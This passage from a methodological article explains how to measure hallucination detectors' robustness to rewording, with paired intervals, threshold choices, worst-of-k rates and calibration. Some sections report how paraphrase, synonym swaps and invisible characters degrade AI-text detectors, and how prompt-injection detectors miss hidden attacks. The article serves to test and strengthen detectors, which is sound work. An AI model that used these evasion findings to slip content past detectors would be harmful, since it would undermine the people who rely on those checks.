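The last step excludes any pair that failed verification from both rates. If an LLM did the verifying, people should still label a random sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that significance tests on an LLM judge's uncorrected scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people.

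### A paired example

Suppose a detector with a frozen threshold scores 200 hallucinated answers in their original wording and again after paraphrase.

| | Caught after paraphrase | Missed after paraphrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in the original wording | 134 | 36 | 170 |
| Missed in the original wording | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The detection rate falls from 170 / 200 = 85% to 140 / 200 = 70%, a drop of 15 percentage points. The drop depends only on the 42 errors whose verdict changed. The detector newly missed 36 and newly caught 6, for a net loss of (36 − 6) / 200, or 15 percentage points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that in comparisons of this kind, items with the same result both times don't show which condition is better.

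To find the uncertainty, we assign each error a value *D*: 1 if the detector catches only the original, −1 if it catches only the paraphrase, and 0 otherwise. The average of *D* is 0.15. *D*² is 1 when the verdict changes and 0 otherwise, so its average is 42 / 200 = 0.21. The variance of *D* is 0.21 − 0.15² = 0.1875, and the standard error of the average is √(0.1875 / 200) = 0.031. The 95% interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or about 9 to 21 percentage points.

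If a tester ignored the pairing and treated the 85% and 70% as results from two unrelated samples, the standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.041, and the interval would widen to about 7 to 23 points. Pairing gives a narrower interval because some errors are easier to detect than others in any wording, and comparing the original and paraphrased versions of each error removes that variation.

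*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis for the same reason when two language models answer the same questions. An unpaired analysis here would need 1.8 times as many errors to be equally precise. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions.

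The two detection rates alone are not enough to calculate the paired interval. Rates of 85% and 70% could also result from 30 lost catches and no new ones, which gives an interval of 10 to 20 points, or from 60 lost and 30 new ones, which gives 6 to 24. Testers should therefore publish all four counts.

The detector still catches 134 of the 170 errors it caught before, or 79%, with a 95% interval of 72% to 84%. Dividing the new detection rate (70%) by the original rate (85%) gives 82%, which is too high because the new rate includes six errors the detector had previously missed.

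A detector with some randomness, such as an LLM judge, would miss some errors it had caught before even if the wording stayed the same. A tester can measure this by scoring the original answers twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control, which compares two samples from the same model, where no real difference exists. If a second run on the original wording caught only 92% of the errors caught in the first, chance alone could explain 8 of the 21 points lost after paraphrasing.

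The usual significance test for paired results is McNemar's test. If paraphrasing had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 would then occur about three times in a million.

### Intervals for a single rate

Each detection rate also needs its own interval. For an observed rate *p* in *n* answers, the Wilson interval is

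(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 140 catches in 200 answers, it runs from 63% to 76%. For 14 in 20, the rate is also 70%, but the interval runs from 48% to 85%. With only 20 answers, the tester can't say whether the detector catches half of such errors or five sixths of them.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small samples. If a detector catches all 20 errors, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 successes don't prove that the detector never fails. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The intervals differ because the familiar formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate *p*, while Wilson's method calculates it from each possible true rate θ and keeps those that satisfy (θ − *p*)² ≤ *z*²θ(1 − θ)/*n*. Solving this quadratic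 inequality for θ gives the formula above.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated tests with a known true rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also performed poorly, while Wilson intervals did well even with few questions.

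For paired differences with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which uses the paired formula above but first adds 1 to each count of changed verdicts and 2 to the number of pairs. In the example with 200 errors, the interval is still about 9 to 21 points. Suppose instead that there are 20 errors, and that after paraphrasing the detector misses four it had caught and catches one it had missed. The observed drop is again 15 points, but the interval runs from −9 to 37, which is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a severe loss.

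### A validation set of 50

A financial study from September 2026 illustrates several of these problems. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, used an automatic detector to count unsupported quantities in summaries of financial texts. Two annotators then labelled a validation set of 50 samples, which the researchers used to estimate the detector's miss rates:

| Type of unsupported claim | Errors found by both annotators | Missed by the detector | Miss rate | 95% Wilson interval |
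|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 88 | 1 | 1.1% | 0.2% to 6.2% |
| Amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 73 | 34 | 46.6% | 36% to 58% |
| Claim without a figure, such as "maintained stable debt levels" | 35 | 16 | 45.7% | 30% to 62% |

The detector clearly does worse on the second and third types, but the individual rates are imprecise. The true intervals are probably wider than these, because the set includes summaries of the same text by different models. The number of judgments is also uncertain, because Li and Liu report 200 for each type but their counts add up to 150.

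They also left out every case that the annotators disagreed on: 8 for the first type, 24 for the second and 40 for the third. Those were probably among the hardest cases, so the miss rates describe only the clearer ones.

Of the 34 misses behind the 46.6% miss rate, 32 came from source texts that contained no absolute figures. In the main results, the detector never flagged an amount without a currency in a summary of such a text. It apparently failed on these texts and had few problems elsewhere, so a validation set with a different mix of sources would have produced a very different miss rate.

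### Several versions of one question

Many testers write several paraphrases of each error. Five paraphrases of each of 200 errors give 1,000 verdicts, but these are not independent, because an error that is hard to detect in one wording is often hard to detect in another.

Miller measured this effect on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Allowing for the shared problems nearly doubled it, to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumed independence.

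A common approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per question and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same question. With five versions of each of 200 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. The extra paraphrases therefore help, but much less than 800 new errors would.

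The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A program draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and takes every version of each. It recalculates the drop in detection, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several questions use the same source document, the program should draw whole documents instead.

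This method is a bootstrap, so it has the small-sample weakness that Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo found. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals with the right coverage. With fewer than about 100 questions, a simpler but less efficient option is to choose one paraphrase of each question at random and use the Bonett–Price interval.

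### Testing many techniques

A suite with seven groups of techniques involves at least seven comparisons. If none of the techniques had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. Separate tests of 14 specific techniques would raise it to 51%.

Holm's method corrects for this by making the smallest *p*-values meet stricter limits. Suppose seven techniques have *p*-values of 0.000003, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6. Five are below 0.05. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first value that exceeds its limit. The third value, 0.012, exceeds 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only the first two results are significant after correction.

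The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and would accept the first three. It limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, whereas Holm's method limits the chance of accepting even one false finding. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an early search for weaknesses, and Holm suits a published claim that a particular technique defeats a detector. The correction has to include every technique tested, even those whose results the tester does not publish. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, applies either correction to all the comparisons it runs.

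Arawjo notes that basic corrections can be too strict when comparisons share the same items, as they do in a matched suite. For samples of at least 30, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for the correlations between those comparisons.

### How many errors to include

The number of errors required depends on the smallest drop worth detecting and on how often verdicts change. For an 80% chance of finding a drop of size δ at the 5% significance level, Kotawala's formula becomes

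*N* = 7.85 × (*r* − δ²) / δ²,

where *r* is the share of errors for which the verdict changes. With *r* = 21%, as in the example, a tester needs:

| Drop to detect | Matched errors needed |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 66 |
| 10 points | 157 |
| 5 points | 652 |

A suite of 200 errors can therefore reliably detect drops of about 9 points or more. A small pilot test can give a rough estimate of *r*.

Kotawala warns about using standard sample-size calculators for paired tests. Some return the sample size for one of two unrelated groups, and a user who then adjusts it for correlation gets about half the number of items needed. In an example with rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, three of the five formulas and tools led to 515 items instead of 1,028.

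These numbers apply to each technique, so dividing a technique's errors by type soon leaves too few in each cell. With 200 errors spread over seven types, each cell has about 29. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness in language models, tests hypotheses only on large pooled groups and reports slices of 30 to 40 pairs with intervals but no significance test. Its software marks any slice with fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample. A tester could likewise test hypotheses about each technique with all error types pooled, and use the individual cells only to suggest what to examine next.

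Showing that a technique is harmless requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within a margin chosen in advance. A nonsignificant drop is not enough, because the sample may have been too small. If 10% of verdicts change and there is no true difference, the formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives 248 as the number of matched errors needed to show that any effect is smaller than 5 points, and 1,546 for a margin of 2 points.

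### Altering the faithful answers too

The 15-point drop concerns only hallucinated answers. A technique can also raise the scores of faithful answers, but a one-sided test, which alters only hallucinated answers, doesn't measure this effect. In Li and Liu's validation set, eight of the nine false alarms on claims without figures involved faithful paraphrases of the source. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a detector of translation errors that can't reliably accept synonyms because some of its training labels marked harmless substitutions, such as "said" for "stated", as hallucinations.

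The most detailed evidence for two-sided testing comes from research on AI-text detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on two collections, RAID and DetectRL. They took 1,440 human-written documents and 720 written by language models from each collection. They applied 11 kinds of alteration to the RAID documents and seven to the DetectRL documents, and applied each one to both human and machine text.

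For each detector, Shill and Nandi set the threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on half the unaltered human documents, for a target false-alarm rate of 1%. On the other half, the rate across all nine detectors was 1.1% on RAID and 0.9% on DetectRL. They applied the same thresholds to every altered document.

They also calculated AUROC in two ways. The one-sided version compares altered machine text with *unaltered* human text, as most earlier studies did, and the two-sided version compares it with *altered* human text. These are the results for Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, on RAID:

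| | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided AUROC | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Two-sided AUROC | – | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Machine texts caught | 74% | 68% | 30% | 80% |
| Human texts flagged | 1% | 14% | 0% | 62% |

Paraphrasing lowered Binoculars' detection rate at the frozen threshold from 74% to 68%, with a 95% interval for the change of −12.9 to −0.8 points. Its one-sided AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, which on its own suggests that Binoculars got better. Both changes were statistically significant. On RAID, paraphrasing raised the one-sided AUROC of five of the nine detectors and lowered the detection rate of all nine.

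AUROC can rise while the detection rate falls, because AUROC also reflects improvements in scores far below the threshold. Suppose a detector flags texts that score above 8, and nearly all human texts score evenly between 0 and 5. If four machine texts score 9, 9, 9 and 2, the detector catches three of them, and the AUROC is about 0.85. If paraphrasing changes those scores to 9, 9, 7 and 7, the detector catches only two, but the AUROC rises to almost 1 because every machine text now outranks nearly every human one. Something similar probably happened to Binoculars, since Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the scores of machine texts more uniform.

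Invisible characters had the most extreme effects. One simple detector scores a text by how predictable it is to a language model. Inserting invisible characters raised its one-sided AUROC on RAID from 0.752 to 0.996, but its two-sided AUROC was only 0.576, and it flagged 98% of the altered human documents. On DetectRL, it flagged all 1,440 altered human documents.

In 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration across both collections, the one-sided AUROC was higher than on the original text, and 31 of these gains were significant. None of the 31 was still a significant gain in the two-sided test.

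Two-sided testing can also make the result look better. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' one-sided AUROC to 0.67. When human texts were altered too, their scores also fell, so the detector still separated them from machine texts fairly well, with a two-sided AUROC of 0.80. But at the frozen threshold it caught only 30% of the machine texts, which is the result that matters if only people trying to evade detection use synonyms.

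### What carries over to hallucination detectors

Hallucination detectors can be tested the same way, by freezing the threshold, altering both correct and incorrect answers, and reporting detection and false alarm rates alongside AUROC. The EMBER benchmark provides evidence that they need this kind of test. Hedging helped GPT-4o catch slightly more errors but more than tripled its false alarms. A test that altered only the incorrect answers would have recorded this as an improvement.

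The size and direction of the effects on AI-text detectors do not carry over to hallucination detectors. A paraphrasing model leaves signs of its authorship on everything it rewrites, but these may barely affect a hallucination detector. Results varied even among AI-text detectors. Synonyms greatly weakened the detectors that use token probabilities but barely affected the two trained classifiers. Paraphrasing raised the detection rates of five of the nine detectors on DetectRL but lowered all nine on RAID.

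False alarms are also easier to define in a hallucination test, because flagging a verified paraphrase of a faithful answer is always a mistake. When an AI-text detector flags a human document that a model has paraphrased, Shill and Nandi count it as a false accusation, while Perrone and Romano's *ARB* counts it as a correct detection.

Shill and Nandi also found that some results depended more on the source model or the length of the text than on the alterations. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on text from ChatGPT but 0.430 on text from an older model, MPT. RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 61% of human texts shortened to 50 words. Earlier results suggested that hallucination detectors may be less sensitive to the choice of model, but testers should check the effects of both model and length. In a matched suite, they can do this by comparing unaltered answers from different models or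 of different lengths.

### Frozen and reset thresholds

Suppose the suite in the worked example also contains 200 faithful answers. The detector flags 10 of them (5%) in their original wording and 24 (12%) after paraphrase. It flags 8 both times, 2 only before paraphrase and 16 only after, so the paired increase is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 11.

With paraphrased answers, the detector therefore catches 70% of errors instead of 85% and raises more than twice as many false alarms. These figures use the frozen threshold, so they apply to a company that keeps its current settings when it starts receiving paraphrased answers.

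A tester can also reset the threshold so that the detector flags only 5% of *paraphrased* faithful answers, using a separate set of them. In this example the threshold would have to rise, and the detection rate would fall below 70%. Suppose it falls to 56%. The following table compares this detector with a second one that starts from the same rates but gives every paraphrased answer a lower score:

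| | Detection, frozen threshold | False alarms, frozen threshold | Detection, threshold reset to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors, original wording | 85% | 5% | 85% |
| First detector, paraphrased | 70% | 12% | 56% |
| Second detector, paraphrased | 45% | 1% | 84% |

The first detector has the more serious problem, because no threshold can restore its original performance. The second detector's scores still separate false answers from faithful ones almost as well as before, and only its threshold is wrong. The frozen results alone make the second detector's decline look larger.

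Real detectors fail in both ways. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that inserts malicious instructions into the text an AI system reads. One detector, ProtectAI-v2, scored harmless documents so high that, with its threshold reset to allow 1% false alarms, it missed at least 98% of attacks hidden in documents. An LLM judge's scores still separated attacks from harmless text, so a new threshold would help that judge.

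The reset result alone would also be misleading. According to Shill and Nandi, DetectRL used a new threshold for each condition, which hid any change in the false-alarm rate. A company can use a reset threshold only if it knows which answers have been altered. If its own editing program rewords every answer, the company can set the threshold on that program's output. But if an attacker paraphrases a few answers among thousands of ordinary ones, the company can't tell which ones need the other threshold, so the frozen result is the relevant one.

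### Errors caught in every rewording

Someone who can try several wordings of an error needs only one to get past the detector. The worst-of-*k* rate accounts for this risk by measuring the share of errors that the detector catches in all *k* rewordings. If a tester writes five paraphrases of each of 200 errors and the detector catches all five for 94 of those errors, the worst-of-5 rate is 47%.

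The rate cannot rise as *k* grows, because each new paraphrase is another chance for the detector to miss. How fast it falls depends on whether the misses are concentrated in the same errors. The table shows two detectors that each catch 70% of individual paraphrases. The first has an independent 70% chance of catching each paraphrase. For the second, 60% of the errors are easy and the rest are hard. It has a 95% chance of catching each paraphrase of an easy error and a 32.5% chance of catching each paraphrase of a hard one.

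| Number of paraphrases (*k*) | All errors equally hard | Easy and hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% |
| 5 | 17% | 47% |
| 10 | 3% | 36% |

Tests that reword questions fit the second pattern better. Yu and colleagues paraphrased 247 TruthfulQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. A single paraphrase made the model answer 39% of them wrong, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 76%. The model therefore answered 24% correctly under all five, three times the 8% expected if failures were independent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that the share of questions that models answered consistently fell steadily with each added paraphrase. Both results concern models answering questions, so the rate of decline for hallucination detectors has to be measured separately.

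A worst-of-*k* rate can be interpreted only if *k* is known. A detector with a worst-of-10 rate of 36% may be as good as one with a worst-of-2 rate of 58%, as the last column shows. To compare suites with different numbers of paraphrases, a tester can estimate the larger suite's rate for a smaller *k*. If the detector catches *c* of an error's *m* versions, the chance that it catches all *k* versions chosen at random from them is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*), where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. For an error caught in 8 of 10 versions, the value for *k* = 5 is 56 / 252, or 22%. Averaging these values over all errors gives an estimate of the worst-of-5 rate.

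Checking that each paraphrase still contains the error matters here for the same reason as in a searched test. If 2% of paraphrases accidentally remove the error and each error is paraphrased ten times, about 18% of errors will have at least one paraphrase that no longer contains them.

For faithful answers, the corresponding figure is the share that the detector flags in *at least one* of *k* rewordings, which rises with *k*. If each paraphrase had an independent 12% chance of being flagged, the share would be 47% for five paraphrases. A detector can get a high worst-of-*k* rate by flagging almost everything, but it would then also flag a high share of faithful answers.

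## Reporting confidence scores for each technique

A detector can have the same detection rate for two techniques even if it scores errors far above the threshold with one and barely above it with the other. Testers should therefore report the scores as well as the detection rates, which requires knowing what the scores mean.

### What a score may mean

A score of 0.8 may be a probability, a point on an arbitrary scale, or the number a language model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence.

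If a detector's score is a probability, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be hallucinated. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested five "decision models", which choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each instead of writing text. A number that looks like a probability may still be a poor guide to whether a verdict is correct. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models judged whether search results were relevant, and their average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was above 95% for both right and wrong yes-or-no verdicts.

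Other scores are not probabilities. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, built a detector that hides a word of the answer, predicts it from the source, and measures how similar the prediction is to the closest word in the source. It flags words with a similarity below 0.68, the threshold that worked best on development data. A similarity of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of words with that score are correct.

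Liu, Xue and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, to state a probability for each verdict. They warn that these stated probabilities are not fully comparable with the decision models' label probabilities.

Confidence expressed in words is even harder to convert into a number. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistent a model's repeated answers were when it used phrases such as "I think". They used the average consistency for each phrase to predict the model's consistency on new questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester therefore can't assign "fairly sure" a value of 0.7 and use it for every dataset.

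Raw scores from different detectors are not comparable either. In Cherif's tests on small models, an NLI detector gave 74% of all answers scores above 0.9. A resampling detector gave most answers scores between 0.05 and 0.20, yet 39% to 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated. A score of 0.15 from the resampling detector was therefore a serious warning, even though the NLI detector scored most answers far higher.

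### The standardised score shift

Shill and Nandi measure how far an alteration moves a detector's scores in units of the detector's own scale. Adapted to hallucinations, the standardised score shift is

shift = (average change in score after alteration) / (average score of hallucinated answers − average score of faithful answers),

where both averages in the denominator come from unaltered text. A tester calculates one shift for hallucinated answers and another for faithful ones.

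Suppose four hallucinated answers score 0.80, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.90, the faithful answers average 0.10, and the threshold is 0.5. Hedging lowers each of the four scores by 0.25. All four remain above the threshold, so the detection rate is still 100%. But the shift is −0.25 / 0.75 = −0.33, so hedging has removed a third of the original gap between the average scores of hallucinated and faithful answers. If adding a second technique lowered the hedged answers' scores by another 0.25, the detector would miss all four errors.

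The two shifts together show how much of the gap remains:

remaining share = 1 + shift of hallucinated answers − shift of faithful answers.

When Shill and Nandi replaced words with synonyms, scores from the AI-text detector Binoculars shifted by −0.74 for machine texts and −0.30 for human texts, measured as fractions of the original gap between the two groups. This left 56% of the gap (1 − 0.74 + 0.30).

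The shift can supplement the detection rate but not replace it, because a small shift doesn't guarantee a small loss of detection. The same synonyms gave the trained classifier RADAR a shift of only −0.09 for machine texts, but its detection rate fell from 24% to 16%, presumably because many of its scores were close to the threshold.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant or adding a constant to them leaves the shift unchanged, but converting probabilities to log-odds changes it. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is the same size in probability as a fall from 0.60 to 0.51, but in odds the first is a fall from 99 to 9 and the second from 1.5 to about 1. Testers should therefore state which scale they used. They should also report the original gap, because a change of only 0.01 would give a weak detector with a gap of 0.02 a shift of 0.5.

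### Calibration within each technique

The shift works for any numerical score, whereas calibration applies only to scores meant as probabilities. Two measures are common. Let *p*ᵢ be the detector's probability that answer *i* is hallucinated, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score is the average squared error over *n* answers:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are hallucinated:

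ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |average score in bin *b* − hallucinated share in bin *b*|,

where *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*. Lower is better for both measures. Some studies, including that of Liu, Xue and colleagues, instead compare a detector's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right, so a reader needs to check which version a table uses.

Suppose a detector gives 1,200 answers a score of 0.10:

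| Wording | Answers | Hallucinated | Share | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Hedged | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 1,200 | 160 | 13% | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Hedged answers with a score of 10% are hallucinated 30% of the time, three times as often as the score implies. When all answers with this score are pooled, 13% are hallucinated, so the detector looks well calibrated, but only because just a sixth of the answers are hedged. With 200 hedged answers, the 95% interval for the 30% is 24% to 37%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

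For a group of answers with the same score *p* and a hallucinated share *r*, the Brier score equals (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). For the hedged answers, that is 0.04 + 0.21, and only the 0.04 comes from poor calibration. The 0.21 would remain even if the detector gave each answer the correct probability of 0.30. Comparing Brier scores between techniques is therefore fair only if they have the same share of hallucinated answers, as they do in a matched suite.

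Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case of this kind. Their predictor estimated how likely a model's answers to computer-security questions were to be correct. Among answers with estimates between 70% and 80%, the estimates averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Estimates averaged about 76% in both groups, so the overestimate in the first and the underestimate in the second nearly cancelled out.

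Fedorova and colleagues use the term multicalibration for calibration that holds within every group on a chosen list. In a test suite, the groups are the techniques. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses a language model's numerical representations of the inputs to search for badly calibrated groups without a list. This could help reveal techniques that a tester hasn't thought of.

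ECE has a similar weakness inside each bin. Suppose 100 answers score 0.12 and 20% of them are hallucinated, while another 100 score 0.18 and 10% are hallucinated. If one bin covers 0.1 to 0.2, its average score and hallucinated share are both 15%, so the ECE is 0. If the two groups are in separate bins, the ECE is 0.08. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) guards against such effects by repeating the calculation with equal numbers of answers in each bin and by reporting the Brier score, which needs no bins.

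Some researchers calculate ECE only for flagged answers. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) points out that this ignores missed hallucinations and adds a Brier score that covers every item. In tests of rewording, missed errors are the main concern, so calibration figures should include unflagged answers.

A detector can be well calibrated without being useful. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, a program that scores every answer 0.05 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. In Cherif's results, semantic entropy had the best ECE of six methods (0.083) after Cherif reversed its scores, but its AUROC was only 0.527. The resampling detector described above ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.638, but had an ECE of 0.372.

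### How common hallucinations are

As the first worked example showed, a flag means less when hallucinations are rarer. If π is the base rate (the share of all answers that are hallucinated), *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*).

Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If half the answers are hallucinated, as in a matched suite, 93% of its flags are correct. If one answer in twenty is hallucinated, 42% are correct.

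Odds are often easier to work with. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that any given answer is hallucinated, multiplied by *D*/*F*. Here *D*/*F* is 14 and the odds of a hallucination are 1 to 19, so the odds that a flag is right are 14 to 19.

This also shows how a technique can make flags less reliable. In the earlier example with a frozen threshold, paraphrasing lowered detection from 85% to 70% and raised false alarms from 5% to 12%. If one answer in twenty is hallucinated, the share of flags that are correct falls from 47% on the original wording to 23% on paraphrases.

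Hallucinations can be rare enough in real use that most of a detector's flags are wrong. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for invented or incorrect references in scientific papers, and assumed that about 2% of references in real submissions are hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 48% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the valid ones, so at that 2% rate about 16% of its flags would be right. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 91% but wrongly flagged 70% of the valid ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right, compared with about 2% if references were flagged at random.

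The *HalluPeer* detector that caught all 20 genuine errors flagged 272 of the 1,161 reviews, so about 7% of its flags were right. On the same reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. It made 17 correct flags and three or four false ones, so about 83% of its flags were right.

Base rates affect calibration too. If a detector is well calibrated on a suite where half the answers are hallucinated, its probabilities will be too high where hallucinations are rarer. If the base rate falls from 50% to 5% and nothing else changes, the odds of a hallucination at every score are divided by 19. An answer scored 0.5 then has a 5% chance of being hallucinated, and one scored 0.9 has a 32% chance.

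The base rate of errors can also differ between techniques. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models' hedged answers were wrong more often than their unhedged ones. A matched suite deliberately removes that difference, so to calculate how likely a flagged hedged answer is to be wrong in practice, a tester needs to label a random sample of real hedged answers.

### Two kinds of error, two groups of scores

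Yamada and Arase's detector shows how much an average score can conceal. They tested it on RAGTruth's question-answering and summarisation tasks and measured the share of hallucinated characters that it flagged:

| Error type | Questions | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseless information, evident | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Baseless information, subtle | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |
| Conflict with the source, evident | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
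| Conflict with the source, subtle | – | 18.3% | 18.3% |

The detector found most of the baseless information and missed most of the conflicts. Baseless information usually resembles nothing in the source, so most of its similarity scores were well below the threshold of 0.68. Conflicts usually involve something the source does discuss, so many of the wrong words had high scores, as faithful words do.

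In one answer, the detector correctly flagged "twenty", where the source had "four to fifteen", with a score of 0.471. Another answer said that a pharmacists' association had "urged" laws that, according to the source, it opposed. "Urged" scored 0.787, higher than any of the three faithful words that Yamada and Arase give as examples, so a threshold high enough to catch this error would also have flagged all three.

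The hallucinated words' scores therefore formed two peaks, one for each kind of error, and an average would fall between them and describe neither kind. This detector's result on a test suite would also depend largely on which errors the suite contained. It would look nearly useless on a suite containing only conflicts, such as wrong enrolment figures and reversed revenue forecasts, but good on a suite of invented details.

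The detector found 82.9% of subtle baseless information and 75.8% of evident baseless information, because most of the subtle examples came from question answering, where it did much better. With the same mix of tasks as the evident examples, the rate for subtle examples would have been about 74%. The rate for subtle conflicts is very uncertain because it is based on only 339 characters.

Calibration also varies with the type of error and the dataset. Across Liu, Xue and colleagues' five decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. GPT-6 Luna, one of the five models, was right less than half the time on RAGTruth at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. The study took its two kinds of factual error from the same datasets but each of its other three error types from different ones, so its results don't fully separate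 the effect of error type from that of the data. Still, calibration measured on one type of error may not hold for another.

### Agreement as a confidence score

Some detectors return only a verdict, but running one in several configurations and counting the flags gives a rough confidence score. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested how informative such a count is. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran this comparison three times in each of four configurations, which differed in how they divided and filtered the passages.

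They then reviewed all 606 flags by hand, and a doctor confirmed the hallucinations. Depending on the configuration, only 45% to 51% of flags were right. Many of the rest were plain mistakes by the checking model, and others involved claims that agreed with another source or another edition of the guidelines. Combining repeated flags on the same claim left 160 distinct claims:

| Configurations that flagged the claim | Claims | True hallucinations | Share |
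|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 | 26% |
| 2 | 35 | 8 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 4 | 55 | 31 | 56% |

Agreement among all four configurations was a useful signal, but 44% of the claims that all four flagged were not hallucinations. All four used the same checking model, so they could repeat the same mistake. Acting only on unanimous flags would also have missed 28 of the 59 confirmed hallucinations.

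The verdicts also varied between runs. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 hallucinations, while three runs of one configuration together caught 71% to 80%. These rates exclude any hallucination that no configuration flagged.

To look for missed errors, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, had disputed 11 of them, and three of those 11 were wrong. The researchers chose the other 89 at random, and two were wrong. Disagreement between the judges was thus a strong warning sign. But the second judge disputed fewer than 4% of all accepted claims, so after weighting, the disputed claims would contain only about a third of the missed errors. This estimate is rough because it rests on five errors, but it suggests that a company that had a person check only disputed claims would still let most of the missed errors through.

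### What to publish for each technique

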